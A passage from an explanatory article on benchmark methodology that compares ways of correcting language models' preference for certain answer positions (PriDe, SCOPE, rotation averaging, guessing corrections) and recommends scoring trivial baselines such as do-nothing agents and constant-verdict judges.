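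| Sydney, Perth, Canberra, Melbourne | 20.7% | 6.9% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| Melbourne, Sydney, Perth, Canberra | 13.6% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 40.9% |
| Average of the logarithms, converted back | 17.1% | 17.1% | 34.1% | 17.1% |
| Rescaled to give the prior | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

In the original order, the model answers C (Sydney). Dividing the first row by the prior and rescaling gives back 45% for Canberra, 15% for Melbourne, 30% for Sydney and 10% for Perth, so the corrected answer is Canberra.

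PriDe then averages the priors of the sampled items and uses the average to correct the probabilities for the other items, which the model answers only once. If the average is again 40% for C and 20% for each other option, probabilities of 30%, 10%, 40% and 20% on a new item become 37.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 25%, and the answer changes from C to A. With a 5% sample and four options, the procedure takes 1.15 times as many prompts as an ordinary run.

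The example works perfectly because it satisfies PriDe's assumptions. A real model's belief in an option may change with the order, and its prior may differ between items. If the preference is stronger on hard items, as it can be in LLM-NRM, an average prior corrects easy items too much and hard ones too little. A preference should matter most when the model has little confidence, and Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed such answers, usually to one of the model's original top two choices.

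The evidence on reusing corrections is mixed. Zheng and colleagues reused priors from one subject area in another and still reduced the preference, though accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different. Bhatt and Ivanova's own correction transferred between datasets in only 22% of cases, and between models or prompt formats in 10%. They counted a transfer as successful only if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy, which is hard to meet when the original gain was close to zero. Even so, estimating the preference again for each model, prompt and benchmark is safer.

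Content-free calibration and PriDe both need a probability for every option, which a closed model that returns only the text "C" does not provide. Zheng and colleagues estimated these probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and using the share of each letter. When PriDe uses a 5% sample of the items, this averages 115 answers per item. A letter that never appears among the 100 has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so the evaluator also has to replace zeros with a small number. Sampling takes even more computation for models that reason at length before each answer.

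A corrected score also describes the model and its correction together. It helps show what the model knows, but people who use the model without the correction will still get the answers its preference produces.

### What each score gives four respondents

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and change the scoring. The classical *correction for guessing*, which comes from human testing, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. A random guess then has an expected value of zero. If a respondent leaves no blanks, the score per item is

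corrected score = (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

*Balanced accuracy* is the unweighted average of the accuracies at the K key positions. *Rotation averaging* is the average accuracy when every item is presented in all K rotations. A stricter version gives credit for an item only if the model gets it right in every rotation.

SCOPE, the method of Jeong and colleagues, instead chooses where to put the correct option. It takes the share p_i of the model's answers at each position in 1,000 null prompts and places the correct option at position i with probability

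q_i = (1/p_i)/(1/p_1 + … + 1/p_K),

so the correct option rarely stands where the model tends to look. If the shares are 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the correct option goes to the third position on only 9% of items. SCOPE also removes the letters and tends to place the distractor closest in meaning to the correct option far away from it.

The table applies these scores to a four-option benchmark where C is correct on 35% of the items and the other three letters are equally common among the rest. Solved and unsolved items have the same distribution of correct letters, and random guesses are independent between rotations. For SCOPE, the respondents that fall back on C chose it in 997 of the 1,000 null prompts and chose each of the other three positions once.

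| Score | Always C | Random | 20% solved, then C | 20% solved, then random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.0% | 25.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Correction for guessing | 13.3% | 0% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 25.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, corrected for guessing | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average over all rotations | 25.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Right in every rotation | 0% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
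| Right in at least three of four rotations | 0% | 5.1% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| SCOPE | 0.03% | 25.0% | 20.03% | 40.0% |

The correction for guessing only rescales accuracy, so it can't fix an unbalanced key or change the ranking of models that answer every item. Balanced accuracy and rotation averaging treat all fallback answers alike, but a constant answer still scores 1/K. In rotation averaging, this is because it is right in exactly one of an item's K rotations. Correcting balanced accuracy for guessing removes that credit without any extra runs.

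This combination can subtract too much, because it treats every error as an unlucky guess. In the earlier example with firm mistakes, it gives 10% to a model that solves 20% of the items. If the model's fallback is always the same letter, counting only the items it answers correctly under every rotation of the options gives the correct 20%.

But requiring a correct answer in every rotation also lowers the score of a model that makes occasional mistakes. A model that knows an answer but slips on 5% of prompts will be right in all four rotations only 81% of the time. With ten options and ten rotations, the figure falls to 60%. Accepting three correct rotations out of four raises the 81% to 98.6% and still gives a constant answer no credit, but random guessing then scores about 5%. Neither rule gives credit for partial knowledge, such as Phi-3-mini's on the radiator question. Publishing both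 the rotation average and the share of questions answered correctly in every rotation avoids having to choose between the two scores.

SCOPE has a more serious problem. The two respondents that solve 20% of the items have the same knowledge, but one scores 20% and the other 40%. Jeong and colleagues prove that a model that guesses according to its null-prompt preference is right with probability

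K/(1/p_1 + … + 1/p_K),

which is at most 1/K. It equals 1/K only for a model with no preference. SCOPE therefore doesn't equalise the benefit of guessing, as Jeong and colleagues intend, but gives models with a strong preference less credit for guesses than models that guess evenly. Placing the correct option at random would give every model exactly 1/K. The competence floor has a similar asymmetry between a constant answer and a coin toss.

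For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, Jeong and colleagues report a probability of 0.004 with SCOPE's placement and 0.25 without it. By their formula, SCOPE would put the correct option in the model's favourite position on at most 0.4% of items.

The limit of 1/K also holds only if the null prompts predict which option the model chooses when it can't solve an item. Cacioli's results with the Llama models show that they may not. If a model chooses C in almost all null prompts but A on the test items it can't solve, SCOPE will put the correct option at A on a third of the items. A model like this that solves 20% of the items will score 46.7%, compared with 40% under random placement.

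### What a benchmark report should publish

Even a score unaffected by a model's preference for certain answers should come with a measurement of that preference, because it affects the answers users get. Hasan and colleagues, for example, report a model's lean toward yes or no instead of removing it through calibration.

For each item, a benchmark report should publish the option the model chose, the order of the options, and the position of the correct answer. It should mark refusals and unreadable replies separately, and give the exact prompt and settings. A table of accuracy by the position of the correct answer would let readers quickly see a strong preference.

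A slightly larger table, with a row for each key position and a column for each chosen position, also shows which wrong options the model chose. Suppose a model solves 20% of 400 items on a balanced key and answers C on the rest. The row for A-keyed items would be 20, 0, 80, 0, and the row for C-keyed items would be 0, 0, 100, 0. A four-option benchmark needs 16 numbers per model, from which readers can calculate balanced accuracy and letter counts, but they need the item-level records to check difficulty or person fit.

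None of this requires extra runs. The next table compares how many prompts the other methods need, counting one prompt per answer and, for PriDe, assuming the evaluator can read option probabilities.

| Method | Extra prompts | Extra prompts on MMLU (14,042 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing choices and accuracy by key position | None | 0 |
| SCOPE | 1,000 null prompts | 1,000 |
| Rotating a sample of 500 items | 500 × (K − 1) | 1,500 |
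| PriDe with a 5% sample | 5% of items × (K − 1) | About 2,100 |
| Rotating every item | All items × (K − 1) | 42,126 |

Rotating 500 items is often the best tradeoff between precision and compute. When accuracy is near 50%, the accuracy for each of the four answer positions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large position preference. Rotating every item is worth the extra compute if small differences between models matter.

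### Scoring trivial policies first

A fixed strategy can also earn credit on tasks without answer options. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might do nothing, send the same reply every time, or copy out everything it can find. Benchmark developers can run these strategies through the scoring program before testing any real model.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested two trivial agents on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The first did nothing and passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program counts the task as a success if the database stays the same, so an agent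 can pass without looking at the ticket. The second agent copied out all the data and passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also tested τ-bench's scoring program and found that an empty record of actions passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. This is slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues reported, but it confirms the problem.

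An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, just as always answering C would score 38% on a benchmark where C is correct that often. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and does nothing on the rest would pass 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38 = 50.4%, if the solved tasks are a typical mix. As with key positions, developers can report success separately for tasks that require a change and tasks that require none. The do-nothing agent would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

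Zhu and colleagues include trivial agents in their checklist for benchmark reports. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, satisfied that item, by reporting the results of a search engine.

Several benchmarks from late 2026 publish the score of a fixed strategy. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that sends one uninformative reply and uses no tools passes none of 397 tasks. *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, reports that an empty submission got an outcome score of zero on every task. Where a file of correct answers existed, submitting it scored about 1, which shows that the scoring program gives credit for correct results.

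Testing a trivial policy can also show which parts of a score are too easy. In *CogArena* (2026), agents take part in psychology experiments. A program with no language model, which pressed random valid keys, got an average overall score of 31.31. An earlier run had shown that random key presses passed some checks too easily, so the developers tightened two, removed one and replaced another.

Once developers know the baseline, they can subtract it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) scores each task as

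gain = (score − trivial baseline)/(highest possible score − trivial baseline).

This is the correction for guessing when the baseline is 1/K and the highest score is 1. *Agent in a Bottle* uses random labels as the baseline in one of its tasks, but random labels score lower than a constant answer if one label is more common than the others. On MedMCQA's key, for instance, a model that always answers A would still show a gain of 11.6% over a random baseline of 25%. Developers should therefore run several trivial policies and report the best one.

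The most common answer is an especially strong baseline when a model grades text against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether medical answers by four models met the criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Always predicting the judge's more common verdict matched 76.0% to 89.4% of its verdicts, depending on the model and the version of HealthBench. A second judge that agreed with the first 85% of the time might therefore be giving the same verdict every time. The balanced accuracy of this constant prediction was 0.50.

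Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the criteria, without the medical answers. It predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. To test the judge directly, they gave it pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and one written to violate it. A judge that always gave the same verdict would get no pairs right, and one that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% right and 25% backwards. Qwen got 37.7% right and 17.8% backwards, and gave both answers the same verdict in the other 44.4%.
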